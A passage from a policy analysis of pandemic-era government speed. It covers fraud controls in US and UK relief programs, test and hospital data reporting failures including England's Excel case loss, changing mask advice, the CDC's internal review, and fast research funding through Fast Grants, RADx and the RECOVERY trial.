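| Paycheck Protection Program | Borrower's statements and documents | 8% | Potential fraud |
| US disaster loans | Mostly self-certification | 33% | Potential fraud |
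| US restaurant and venue grants, 2021 | Stronger screening | About 0.5% | Fraud, by the SBA's estimate |

Self-certified programs generally had higher rates of fraud or improper payments, but only rows that measure the same thing are comparable. The best comparison is between Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and unemployment benefits as a whole. The two British estimates are almost the same, partly because the loan estimate misses so much.

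Changes within a single program are better evidence because the applicants and definitions stay roughly the same. Britain's fund for zoos strengthened its controls after an audit, and its estimated rate of fraud and error fell from 15.8 percent to 1.68 percent. The first wave of schemes accounted for 90 percent of the losses from local councils' grants to businesses.

The SBA presents the restaurant and venue grants, with a fraud rate of 0.5 percent, as proof that its later controls worked. That rate is less impressive if theaters had to wait five months for grants. By commonly reported dates, Congress created the venue program in December 2020, and the first grants did not arrive until late May 2021.

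### What a week's delay would have cost

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents exceeds the harm that the delay does to honest applicants. Bounce Back Loans allow a rough calculation, because the British Business Bank estimated that up to 2.3 percent of approved applications were multiple applications, which broke the rule of one loan per business. Suppose the government had made lenders hold every loan for a week to look for duplicates:

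- 1.5 million loans × 2.3 percent = 34,500 duplicates
- 34,500 × £31,000, the average loan = about £1.07 billion
- if borrowers never repaid half of that, the loss prevented = about £535 million
- £535 million ÷ about 1,465,000 other loans = about £365 per loan

On these assumptions, the check was worth making if a week's wait cost the average honest borrower less than £365. If each business failure cost society £100,000, the savings would have been cancelled out if the delay closed about one business in 270.

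Nobody knows how much harm a week's delay would have done. It could have ruined a restaurant that was days from missing its rent, but it would have barely affected a business that borrowed as a precaution. The furlough scheme was already paying most of the wages of staff sent home, which made waiting less dangerous. Still, a week's delay in May 2020 might have closed one business in 270, so ministers had reason to refuse it for this check alone.

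The trade-off depends heavily on how long a check takes. If the harm from waiting grows in proportion to the delay, a one-day check is worthwhile as long as a full week's wait would cost the average borrower less than about £2,550. Computers can do some checks almost immediately.

### Checks that took little time

British banks could have checked for duplicate loans much earlier. Cifas, an existing fraud prevention service, let them share data on who had borrowed. The check became available on 2 June 2020, about a month after the scheme opened, and compulsory on 25 June. By then banks had lent about two thirds of the money. HM Treasury's report estimates that starting earlier could have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds of fraud and error.

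In July, after lenders had paid out 69 percent of the money, the government began using the public company register to flag inactive companies. It began a full assessment of the scheme's fraud risks only in October. Ministers may have had to accept weak controls on the first day to launch the loans within two weeks of the idea, but that does not explain a five-month wait for a risk assessment.

The United States also had a quick check available, since the Social Security Administration can confirm whether a Social Security number exists and matches a person's name and date of birth. By commonly reported figures, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee found in January 2023 that borrowers had used 69,323 questionable numbers to get $5.4 billion in Paycheck Protection and disaster loans.

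That sum is 15 percent of the SBA's estimate of likely fraud and less than 3 percent of the inspector general's. Matching the numbers would have been worthwhile, but it would not have stopped a thief who had someone's real name, number and date of birth, or a real owner who exaggerated the size of their business.

Other checks could have caught some of these people. In 2021 the SBA began checking disaster loan applications against tax records and Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that helps agencies spot ineligible recipients. Both existed before the pandemic. The SBA itself said, in DeVries's reply, that its previous leadership had weakened controls "unnecessarily".

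Hayhoe criticizes British departments for ending the discussion about fraud once a minister ordered them to go ahead. They could have launched a scheme with few checks and added more each week. This would have protected the money not yet paid out, although it would not have stopped the first wave of fraudsters, who often apply as soon as a scheme opens.

### Paying first and recovering later

Light checks mattered more because governments have recovered little of the money they lost. Britain has recovered £1.8 billion of the £10.9 billion it lost, or 17 percent. HMRC, which has long experience of investigating tax fraud, recovered £1.3 billion of that, about a quarter of the losses in employment support. All other departments together recovered about £0.5 billion of the remaining £5.9 billion, or 8 percent.

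By May 2023, American states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1 percent of the fraud GAO estimated. More money came back from the SBA's disaster loans. Banks had returned more than $8 billion and borrowers another $20 billion, according to the agency's inspector general (Ware 2023), though borrowers can return money for honest reasons. His office's investigations of the two loan programs had led to 553 convictions by June 2023. In August 2022, Congress extended the time limit for prosecuting fraud in both programs to 10 years.

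In December 2025, a similar British law doubled the time limit for civil claims over COVID-19 fraud from 6 to 12 years and allowed investigators to recover debts directly from bank accounts and earnings, according to the UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026). The extension does not apply to HMRC. By June 2026, the authorities had banned 2,940 company directors and secured criminal outcomes against 86 people over the loan schemes. A new enforcement service planned to start using its powers that autumn.

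Late enforcement also hurts honest businesses. To stop borrowers from closing their companies to avoid repaying, the government blocked about 250,000 companies with outstanding COVID-19 loans from dissolving. Around 70,000 repaid their loans or withdrew their applications to dissolve, but about 180,000 remained blocked in late 2025. Many had failed for ordinary commercial reasons, and officials had no clear way to separate them from the suspected frauds.

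The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that preparing for the next crisis matters more than recovering further losses from the last one. The British government has promised to include fraud controls in its emergency plans and exercises. It will also require small companies to file profit and loss accounts, which would give officials a record to compare with the turnover applicants claim. In June 2026 it postponed that requirement by a year, to April 2028.

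## Public health data and official guidance

Relief agencies could have checked many applications against records the government already held. American health agencies often lacked the records they needed, because test results and hospital figures reached them late, in the wrong form or not at all. British buyers similarly lacked figures on hospitals' stocks of PPE. Health agencies were also slow to advise the public, which was connected to the lack of data, since agencies that get information about an epidemic late are usually late to issue advice.

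### From the laboratory to the national count

In the United States, a positive test result usually passed through a laboratory, a local or state health department and the CDC before it joined the national count. The CARES Act required every testing site to report every result, including negative ones, according to CDC's *How to Report COVID-19 Laboratory Data* (2020). Sites generally had to report to the health department where the patient lived, not to the CDC, so a laboratory that served several states had to follow several sets of rules. Colorado told laboratories to report electronically rather than by fax, while Connecticut had its own forms for cases and laboratory findings, according to a comparison on LIMSwiki.

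By July 2020, American laboratories were running more than half a million tests a day. Some results reached health departments through a data feed, but others came by phone, email, post or fax, according to a New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer. Larger laboratories could often afford software to send results electronically, but smaller ones tended to fax because it was cheaper (Advisory Board, 2020). Faxing also complied with federal standards for sharing health data.

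Faxed results then waited until someone picked them up and typed them in. In Harris County, which includes Houston, the health department's fax machine left hundreds of pages of results across the floor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Fax machines, old tech slow COVID-19 test results and data reporting*. Some doctors faxed results to the personal number of the department's head. Staff put those pages in an envelope marked "confidential" and walked them to the epidemiologists, according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Bottleneck for US Coronavirus Response* (2020). Some reports also arrived twice, lost information on the way or went to the wrong department.

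The CDC could ask states for their data but generally could not require it, and in 2022 it still listed mandatory data reporting among the powers it needed. Faster laboratory testing therefore did not necessarily speed up the count. Reporting delays also gave contact tracers a late start, and by the time they called, an infected person's contacts might already have passed on the virus.

### The switch in hospital reporting

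Hospital data had a shorter reporting route, but the federal government changed it during a surge. In April 2020 the federal health department, HHS, created a database called HHS Protect to track beds, protective equipment and treatments, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Nextgov's *HHS’ ‘Frequent and Significant Changes’ to COVID Data Reporting Left Hospitals Behind* (2021) lists five ways hospitals could submit data to it, including through their state, through a system run by the company TeleTracking, and through the CDC's existing National Healthcare Safety Network.

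On Friday 10 July, HHS published new instructions that removed the CDC's network from the reporting process. By the following Wednesday, hospitals could no longer use the network for these reports, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Redfield and Arrieta defended the change in *CDC Director Dr. Robert R. Redfield and HHS Chief Information Officer*, arguing that a single route would reduce duplicate reporting and that TeleTracking could add new questions quickly. An HHS spokesman also complained that only 85 percent of hospitals had reported to the CDC's voluntary system. HHS had already tried to pressure hospitals into reporting by making their access to certain COVID-19 treatments depend on it, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2020).

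The first results were poor. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the CDC's public figures on hospital capacity had disappeared. Two weeks after the switch, the founder of a tracking website complained in a report carried by Michigan Public (2020) that the promised daily updates had never happened, although hospitalizations were rising in 29 states. The report also found that 92 percent of hospitals were now reporting, up from 85 percent but short of the 100 percent the government had said it required.

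The data did improve. By most accounts, HHS began requiring hospitals to report data to take part in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, in September 2020, and published figures for individual hospitals that December. Few hospitals can afford to lose Medicare, so this rule probably did more than the new software to make the data complete. HHS could have applied the same rule to reporting through the CDC's network. GAO (2021) recommended that an expert committee help set reporting standards, but HHS had not created one by June 2021.

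### How England lost 15,841 cases

England had a single national system for test results, unlike the patchwork of systems in the United States. It still lost thousands of cases for up to a week when transferring data between two of its own computers.

Commercial laboratories sent their results to Public Health England, the national public health agency, as plain text files. An automatic process copied these into Excel templates and uploaded them to the central system. The BBC News article *Excel* explained that the agency's developers had chosen XLS, a file format from 1987 that holds only 65,536 rows. Each case took up many rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process dropped the rest. The format that replaced XLS in 2007 holds 16 times as many rows.

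Public Health England discovered overnight on 2 October 2020 that cases were missing from the official count. The count had left out 15,841 cases over the previous eight days, most of them from the last few days, according to the agency's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). The Strathspey Herald reported that the government announced 6,968 new cases on 2 October and left out 4,786. That was about two fifths of the day's cases.

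Patients received their results as usual, with advice to isolate, but contact tracers didn't know about these cases. As a quick fix, the agency split the data into smaller batches and kept using Excel. Hancock, the health secretary, told Parliament that the government had decided two months earlier to replace the old system. In the meantime, a simple daily comparison of the number of cases the laboratories sent with the number that arrived would have revealed the gap on the first day.

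### What the delay did to the epidemic

The error affected some districts far more than others, apparently by chance. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) treated it as a natural experiment, an event that divides people into comparison groups roughly as a trial would. Public Health England had not said where the missing cases were, so the two economists worked it out from old versions of the public data. For tests taken from 20 to 27 September, they subtracted the cases known on 2 October from the final count, which gave 7,242 late cases across 315 districts.

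The researchers then examined whether infections rose faster in districts with more late cases per person, after adjusting for each district's earlier epidemic trend. In one version of the analysis, they paired similar districts. Adur and Watford, for example, had closely matched epidemics, but Adur had 6.3 late cases per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.4.

In Fetzer and Graeber's main analysis, each late case was followed by about 25 additional infections over six weeks. Depending on the method, they estimated a total of 127,000 to 185,000 extra infections and 1,500 to 2,000 extra deaths. Those deaths would be at least 30 percent of all COVID-19 deaths in the period. They advised against taking the size of the effect at face value. In the published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), they estimated that timely tracing cut later infections by 63 percent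 and deaths by 66 percent.

*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) used the actual patient records and found a much smaller effect. The study compared 15,285 affected patients with 43,742 others who tested positive at about the same time. Tracing took a median of six days in the affected group and three in the other. The study also followed the patients' contacts and the contacts of those who became infected. Among these second-round contacts, 7.9 percent of people outside the household caught the virus where tracing had been delayed, compared with 5.9 percent where it had not. Hospital admissions were almost the same, and deaths were too rare to compare.

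The two results are very far apart. Findlater and colleagues found no increase in infections within households, and their infection rates imply roughly 90 extra infections among the contacts patients named outside their households. Their method would miss a stranger infected in a pub by someone who hadn't been warned, but it would take a huge number of such infections to get from 90 to 127,000, even with six weeks of spread.

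Timing may have inflated the higher estimate. Fetzer and Graeber's count of late cases starts on 20 September, and their main adjustments use data on the epidemic only up to that day. A district where an outbreak took off that week would have had more late cases and also more infections in October, even if late tracing had caused none of those infections. The paired comparison is less prone to this bias because it also uses some later figures.

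Some of Findlater's colleagues worked for the agency that replaced Public Health England, and that agency had an interest in a reassuring answer, but their data were better. The delay probably caused some extra infections, though far fewer than 127,000. Their result also suggests that English contact tracing was generally too slow. If three days was normal, tracers were already reaching many contacts too late, so another three days made less difference.

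Reviewers have not settled whether the tracing failure had an effect. Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, rated Fetzer and Graeber's study "moderate" and Findlater and colleagues' "weak". An earlier review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, included just one natural experiment on the failure. It rated that study high quality and interpreted it as not suggesting an effect.

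### Denmark's linked records

In Denmark, a test result could reach the national count without anyone retyping it. Reportedly, every resident has a personal number that doctors, hospitals and laboratories use, and since 2010 microbiology laboratories have sent their results automatically to one national database. During the pandemic, the state's disease institute could link those results to hospital admissions and, later, to vaccinations.

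The same records let researchers quickly answer new questions, including whether one infection protects people from another, the question behind WHO's warning about immunity passports. By March 2021 Danish researchers had studied the test records of about 4 million people, more than two thirds of the population. They found that an earlier infection gave about 80 percent protection, but only 47 percent for people aged 65 and over.

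Denmark has about six million people and a public health service, which makes a system based on a common patient number easier to run. The United States has no such number, and since the late 1990s Congress has barred HHS from spending money to adopt one, largely because of privacy concerns. England has the NHS number, which Findlater and colleagues used to connect test, hospital and death records, but a common number can't help if a computer drops a record before anyone links it.

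### Changing advice on masks

The CDC and WHO both first advised healthy people against wearing masks, then later changed that advice. The table uses commonly reported dates.

| Date | Agency | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2020 | WHO | People without symptoms do not need masks in the community |
| 27 February 2020 | CDC | No masks for the healthy public |
| 3 April 2020 | CDC | Cloth face coverings in public places where distancing is difficult |
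| 6 April 2020 | WHO | Still no general recommendation, but factors for governments to consider |
| 5 June 2020 | WHO | Governments should encourage fabric masks where the virus is spreading and distancing is difficult |
| 13 May 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people can stop wearing masks in most places |
| 27 July 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people should wear masks indoors again where transmission is high |

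The CDC recommended face coverings nine weeks after WHO declared an emergency, and WHO did so nine weeks after the CDC. Officials had given three reasons for not recommending them earlier: hospitals were short of masks, there was little evidence that masks protected the public, and people without symptoms were thought to rarely spread the virus. By March the third reason was clearly weakening, and the CDC cited spread by people without symptoms when it changed its advice.

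WHO waited for more direct evidence about masks in everyday use. That standard is sensible for a drug with serious side effects, but weaker evidence could have justified a provisional mask recommendation because cloth masks are cheap and easy to stop wearing. The delay may have done less damage than its critics assume, because promoting masks reportedly reduced symptomatic infections by only about 9 percent in a large trial in Bangladesh.

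### The CDC's review of itself

In April 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, ordered a review of how the agency turned science into advice. James Macrae, an official from another health agency, conducted about 120 interviews with staff and outsiders. That August Walensky told employees that the CDC was responsible for "pretty dramatic, pretty public mistakes, from testing to data to communications", according to Relias Media's *CDC Struggles to Regain Public Health Footing*.

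In its summary, the CDC acknowledged that its academic approach had sometimes slowed urgent action. Hiring and promotion depended too heavily on publishing papers, which gave scientists a reason to save findings for journals. Drafts went through clearance, the agency's internal review, before publication. Macrae recommended fewer layers of clearance and asked reviewers to comment on the science rather than on their wording preferences.

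The CDC wrote separate guidance documents for many audiences, often with so many caveats and footnotes that readers missed the main message. Much of the emergency staff was on loan from other parts of the agency, often for only 30 to 60 days, so priorities shifted and the work lacked continuity. Macrae wanted staff assigned for six months to a year, deadlines based on when decision-makers needed an answer, and early release of findings with a plain statement of how certain the findings were.

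The CDC showed that it could publish quickly when, on 30 July 2021, it released a report on a Delta variant outbreak in Massachusetts that officials had detected only a week earlier. But it had already changed its mask advice on 27 July, so for three days outsiders could not check the evidence behind the change.

Macrae used interviews to explain how clearance could slow advice, but he did not measure how long clearance took. The review also did not cover political interference. In spring 2020, the White House reportedly held back a 17-page CDC guide to reopening schools, restaurants and other places, and faster clearance inside the CDC would not have released it.

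### The cost of reversals

People who defend slower guidance argue that each reversal makes the public less willing to follow the next advice. In May 2021 the CDC told vaccinated Americans they could stop wearing masks, and less than 11 weeks later it told many of them to resume. According to commonly reported polling figures, the share of Americans who thought public health officials were doing a good or excellent job fell from 79 percent in March 2020 to 50 percent in January 2022. About 60 percent said the changes in advice had confused them.

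Trust fell for many reasons, including political disputes over lockdowns and vaccines, so the polls can't show how much the reversals contributed. A slower process might not have prevented the reversals. The CDC changed its advice in July 2021 largely because Delta spread more easily, including among vaccinated people, and a few more weeks of clearance in May would not have shown how far Delta would spread.

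The first reversal on masks was more avoidable. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told people to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the general public but that health workers needed them. He could have said that hospitals needed the supply and that nobody yet knew how much masks would help everyone else. Officials could then have changed the advice in April without contradicting themselves. Stating the level of certainty, as Macrae proposes, would therefore make early advice easier to revise.

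### Repairs and cuts by 2026

Some of the American repairs have lasted. Electronic case reporting automatically notifies the health department when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease. By commonly reported figures, fewer than 200 health facilities had it in early 2020, and tens of thousands now do. Hospital reporting returned to the CDC's network in December 2022.

The legal powers to collect data did not last as long. The US federal requirement for laboratories to report COVID-19 results ended with the public health emergency in May 2023. The requirement for hospitals lapsed at the end of April 2024, and a new Medicare rule restored it that November. England replaced Public Health England with a new agency in 2021. In March 2023 it ended its large household infection survey, which had tested people at random and so did not depend on who came forward for a test.

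The United States made deeper cuts in 2025. HHS dismissed about 2,400 CDC employees that April, nearly a fifth of the agency's staff. It also tried to take back about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, some of which paid for disease tracking, though a court blocked the cut in states that sued. In October it sent dismissal notices to staff who produced the CDC's weekly scientific report, which had published the Delta findings, but withdrew the notices within days. The CDC still has no general power to require states to send it their data.

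## Fast research funding and clinical trials

Health agencies were slow to advise people partly because the research they needed did not exist yet. In January 2020 doctors knew of no drug that worked against COVID-19, and nobody could buy a home test. Scientists needed money to work on these problems, but NIH, the main public funder of American medical research, normally takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application, according to a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*. At that pace, a scientist who applied on 30 January, when WHO declared an emergency, would have heard back between mid-August 2020 and September 2021.

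Typically, 10 to 20 scientists and officials review a successful NIH application in three phases, and the process favors projects that most of them like. This is a reasonable way to protect public money in a normal year, but much of the wait it causes turned out to be unnecessary in 2020.

### Fast Grants

Fortune (2023) traces Fast Grants to a five-minute call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants to study the new virus. Collison, Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants about 10 days after having the idea. Private donors funded it, and some gave a million dollars or more without ever speaking to the three founders.

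Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research program and already be working on COVID-19. The application form took less than half an hour to complete. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in a week. Twenty scientists, mostly early in their careers, scored the applications. At least three of them read each successful application, but strong support from one or two was enough for funding. The first winners heard back within 48 hours, while decisions in later rounds took up to two weeks.

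Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The program raised more than $50 million in 2020 and made over 260 grants, an average of roughly $190,000 each. It funded only about 4 percent of applications, so its speed did not come from approving every request.

One grant went to SalivaDirect, a Yale team that showed saliva worked as well as a nasal swab for coronavirus tests, at a time when swabs were scarce. Other grants paid laboratories to track new variants, which the founders say helped raise American surveillance sequencing about sixfold around the start of 2021. Early results from a trial of a cheap generic drug, by most accounts the antidepressant fluvoxamine, suggested 40 percent fewer hospital admissions. The final reduction was closer to a third, and the FDA declined to authorize the drug for COVID-19 in 2022.

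The founders later surveyed the recipients. Of those who replied, 64 percent said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said the grant sped it up by a few months. This is weak evidence because reportedly only 81 people answered, all of them had received money, and scientists have reason to speak well of a funder they might need again. The survey also had no control group, though the founders could have used their own files to compare projects that narrowly won a grant with projects that narrowly missed one. They concede that most recipients might have found the money eventually, and they guess that some important work happened about six months sooner.

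Fast funding also did not guarantee fast research. Fast Grants paid for several drug trials in the United States, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. The founders had cut the time for funding decisions to two days, but they had no control over how long these approvals took.

### A staged contest for new tests

NIH moved much faster when it dropped its usual procedure. In April 2020 it started the Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics initiative (RADx) with $1.5 billion of federal stimulus money. One part of it, RADx Tech, offered test developers a share of up to $500 million. Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels*, describe how the contest worked:

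1. A panel of eight people from business, medicine and NIH read every application, usually within one business day. NIH decided after nine days on average whether to continue.
2. Specialists spent about two weeks with each surviving applicant, checking the technology and improving the plan.
3. A panel of 19 discussed the results without the applicant in the room and voted. NIH made its funding decision an average of 35 days after the application arrived, compared with about six months for its small-business grants.
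4. Winners first got money to prove that their test worked, and then, if it did, larger sums for authorization studies and factories.

By the spring of 2021, 703 applications had led to 138 of these close examinations and 60 funded projects. The process suited companies with a good device but a poor business plan, which an ordinary reviewer would have had to reject based on the written application. It also relied on an existing NIH network of centers for developing simple tests, which the Boston consortium that ran the reviews had been coordinating for over two years.

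The first RADx test for use in clinics and similar places won emergency authorization within 10 weeks of the program's launch. At the end of July, NIH picked its first seven projects for large-scale production, at a cost of $248.7 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH picks 7 COVID-19 diagnostic tests in 'Shark Tank' competition*. NIH had hoped to offer Americans millions of easy-to-use tests a week by the end of summer, but the first over-the-counter home test did not receive authorization until December.

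NIH's *RADx Tech* (2024) reports 55 authorized tests and a capacity of more than 7.8 billion tests and test products by April 2023. That figure measures what manufacturers could supply, not what people used. About half of the added capacity came from a side program, begun in October 2021, in which NIH ran checks agreed with the FDA on tests already sold abroad. The same program supported 12 of the 18 over-the-counter tests.

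Those foreign tests existed without NIH's help, so its contribution was to save weeks or months of regulatory time. This was useful, but NIH could have done it much earlier. Two months after the side program began, home tests reportedly sold out across the country as the Omicron variant spread. RADx's contribution to the other half is harder to judge, because it chose the strongest applicants, and some of them would probably have found private investors when demand for tests was so high. Tessier and his co-authors belong to the consortium that ran the reviews, but they acknowledge that it would be informative to compare the commercial results with those of other programs.

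### Does fast funding favor known names?

Reviewers with a short application and little time may rely on the applicant's reputation. The pattern of Fast Grants awards is consistent with this concern, since a large share of the money went to scientists at 20 leading universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley.

The founders reply that their reviewers gave no points for an applicant's institution, whereas NIH scores it. Many of the well-placed scientists they funded had received little or nothing from anyone else, although the founders had expected famous universities to have plenty of money and had hoped to find good work elsewhere. They also admit that they put speed ahead of perfection or fairness.

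This shows that the money was useful where it went, but it does not rule out bias toward established institutions. Reviewers could still notice an applicant's institution when it was left off the score sheet, and they came from top universities and laboratories. Some bias was tolerable in April 2020, when an established laboratory could start work the next day, but it would do more harm in a permanent program because newcomers would lose out year after year. RADx's two weeks of close examination were a partial remedy, since they gave unknown applicants a chance to prove themselves in person.

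### One trial for a whole health service

The most useful pandemic research on treatments came from RECOVERY, a British trial led by two Oxford professors, Peter Horby and Martin Landray. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby*, Horby (2024) told the UK inquiry that it began as an application for a trial in China, which he submitted to an emergency research call that closed on 13 February 2020. The funders agreed on 5 March, but by then China had its epidemic under control, so they asked him to consider moving the trial to Britain or the EU.

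Landray had a new protocol drafted by the next day. England's chief medical officer endorsed the plan on 10 March, the funders confirmed a grant of £2.1 million on 14 March, and the first patient joined on 19 March, 13 days after the first draft. Most accounts give a figure of nine days, but they start counting at different points. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) counts from the protocol's submission, while the University of Oxford counts from the trial's official designation as urgent research.

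| Funder | Time from application to funding decision |
|---|---|
| NIH, ordinary grants | 200 to 600 days |
| NIH, small-business grants | About 6 months |
| RADx Tech | 35 days on average |
| British emergency call (RECOVERY) | About 30 days to confirmed grant |
| Fast Grants | 2 days at first, later up to 14 |

RECOVERY required very little work from doctors. A computer assigned each patient at random either to the hospital's usual care or to usual care plus a drug. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later, which the team could check in hospital and death records, so busy ward staff didn't have to fill in long forms. The design goes back to the large, simple trials that the Oxford statistician Richard Peto had promoted since the 1970s, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*.

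The national health service helped the trial recruit quickly. One set of ethical and regulatory approvals covered the whole country, and hospitals already had research nurses paid through a national network. The four chief medical officers wrote to staff that, where possible, patients should get unproven coronavirus treatments only as part of a trial. By 3 April, 132 hospitals were taking part, and by 8 June the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients.

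Even so, the trial recruited only about 15 percent of eligible patients, and the rate varied from 3 to 80 percent between hospitals. Better recruitment would have saved more lives, but far fewer than the roughly 2,880 by mid-July that Knowlson and Torgerson estimate. They calculate that if every hospital had recruited half of its eligible patients, the main result would have come on 9 April. That date is too early, because it allows only eight days between the last enrollment and the announcement. Eight days was enough in June because the trial already had 10,000 patients by mid-May, so nearly all of them had completed their 28 days of follow-up by the announcement. Patients who joined in the last days of March would not have completed theirs until late April, after the worst of the first wave.

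### The dexamethasone result

On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that 2,104 patients received the drug and were compared with 4,321 who did not. Among patients on ventilators, 41.4 percent died with usual care, and the drug lowered that by about 12 percentage points, saving one life for every eight patients treated. Among those who only needed oxygen, the drug lowered the death rate from 26.2 to 22 percent, saving one life for every 24 treated. It did not help patients who needed neither oxygen nor a ventilator.

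Few experts had expected this result. On 9 March, government advisers had ranked steroids fourth among possible treatments, behind three antivirals. Nicholas White, an expert witness, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the result "was a surprise, but it saved lots and lots of lives". RECOVERY could test a lower-ranked drug because it was designed to test many treatments. It eventually tested 16 COVID-19 treatments, of which four reduced deaths.

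The team published the result by press release a month before the full paper appeared in a journal, and some critics objected. Knowlson and Torgerson calculate that about 260 British patients survived in that month because hospitals could start using the drug immediately. England's health service gives a much larger estimate of 22,000 lives saved in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021, but this covers the drug's whole benefit. Only part of that benefit came from speed, since another trial would probably have found the same effect later.

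### Trials too small to give an answer

A benefit of four percentage points is worth having, but a small trial can't detect it. With 100 patients in each group and death rates around 25 percent, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about six points in either direction. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit that dexamethasone gave patients on oxygen.

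Most researchers ran trials that were far too small. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), two FDA officials, reportedly examined nearly 2,900 treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials worldwide and found that only about 5 percent belonged to trials that were both randomized and big enough to give a clear answer. The other trials still required patients, staff and money.

American doctors gave patients unproven treatments outside randomized trials. More than 100,000 of these patients received convalescent plasma, which comes from the blood of people who have recovered. The RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 11,558 patients and found that plasma did not help. The FDA had also authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that RECOVERY found did not help hospital patients with COVID-19.

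Supporters of wider access argued that it was wrong to withhold a safe drug from someone who might die without it. Horby calls this view "wholly misguided" and wants Britain to lobby against emergency authorization of unproven treatments whenever a trial is feasible. He has a stake in the matter, but most of the drugs that early national guidelines recommended turned out not to work, which supports his view. His argument is weaker when a patient's hospital has no trial to join, because withholding a drug there produces no evidence either.

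Large trials could also run across several countries. WHO launched its Solidarity trial on 18 March, a day before RECOVERY enrolled its first patient. By commonly reported figures, Solidarity had enrolled about 11,300 patients in 30 countries by early October, a number RECOVERY had reached in 81 days. Solidarity showed that four repurposed drugs did little or nothing. Unlike RECOVERY, which needed approval only once, it needed approval in each country.

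### What remained by 2026

RECOVERY itself slowed down before the pandemic was over. On 12 October 2021 its leaders began asking the health department for molnupiravir, a new antiviral pill. The panel that recommended drugs for trials had disbanded and had to reconvene. It approved the request in December, but officials refused to supply the drug and relented only after Horby and Landray wrote to the chief medical officer. The first patient joined on 24 January 2022, 104 days after the first request. The trial enrolled 923 people for this comparison, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Horby suspects that complacency or fatigue had set in.

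The trial closed its last COVID-19 comparisons in March 2024 and now studies influenza and pneumonia. The team had proposed using unspent money from its British funders to keep the trial running and study flu, which Horby considers the most likely cause of the next pandemic, but the funders asked for the money back. In her April 2026 report, Hallett listed faster approval and recruitment for clinical trials among the parts of the response that Britain should build into its plans.

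RADx has kept more of its structure, and NIH has used the same staged contest for other diseases. VentureWell's *RADx® Programs* credits the contest with the first rapid hepatitis C test to win FDA approval. Fast Grants was temporary, but it encouraged imitators. In December 2024, the Good Science Project described one that had made 250 small grants in three years. Collison and Hsu also helped found the Arc Institute, a research center in California that reportedly gives its scientists eight years of funding to spend as they choose.

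Ordinary trials in Britain went back to taking much longer to set up. In April 2025 the government reportedly set a target to cut setup time to 150 days by March 2026, because it had usually been more than 250.

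## What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

By the usual count, Britain set up the RECOVERY trial in nine days, but ordinary trials there later took more than 250 days to set up. Both could use the same hospitals and regulators, so national wealth or competence can't explain much of the difference in speed. The table gives the longest lag in each of the nine cases and five more specific factors that might explain it. Several entries are judgment calls because most of the cases include both fast and slow episodes.

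| Case | Longest lag | Existing machinery | Who could commit money | Who bore the cost of failure | Independent attempts | Could the buyer check what it got? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus tests (US) | Delivery | Yes, but in another laboratory | CDC managers | Patients who went untested | 1 until 29 February | Yes, each laboratory did |
| Vaccine development | Delivery, mostly trials | Years of research on related viruses | US government and companies | Taxpayers and companies | 6 in the US program | Yes, in large trials |
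| Buying vaccines (UK and EU) | UK: delivery; EU: decision, then delivery | No vaccine buyer in either | UK: four ministers; EU: Commission with a 27-country board | Mainly taxpayers | UK: 7; EU: 8 | Vaccines yes, factories only partly |
| PPE (UK) | Recognition that the old contracts had failed | Depleted stockpile, unrehearsed plans | Health department | Taxpayers | Thousands of suppliers | Often only after delivery |
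| Ventilators and field hospitals (UK) | Delivery | Manufacturers, but few spare nurses | Cabinet Office and health department | Taxpayers | 17 in the Ventilator Challenge | Yes, for most machines |
| Income support (US and UK) | Delivery to people missing from the records | Tax and payroll records; old unemployment systems | Lawmakers and treasuries | Taxpayers | Several programs, for different people | Only where records existed |
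| Fraud in relief programs (US and UK) | Decision to add checks | Databases that agencies ignored at first | Ministers and agency heads | Taxpayers | Many lenders, most with little reason to check | Yes, but often too late |
| Data and official guidance | US data: delivery; mask advice: decision | Fragmented in the US, linked in Denmark | Agencies with little power over states | The public | Many incompatible reporting routes | Seldom |
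| Research funding and trials | Decision, then ethics approvals | Trial networks in the UK and US | Funders | Taxpayers and donors | Over 260 Fast Grants; 16 treatments in RECOVERY | Yes, in randomized trials |

### Machinery within reach

American stimulus payments are the best evidence that having systems already in place helped governments move fast. The second round went out much faster than the first, probably because the government now had a list of people it had paid.

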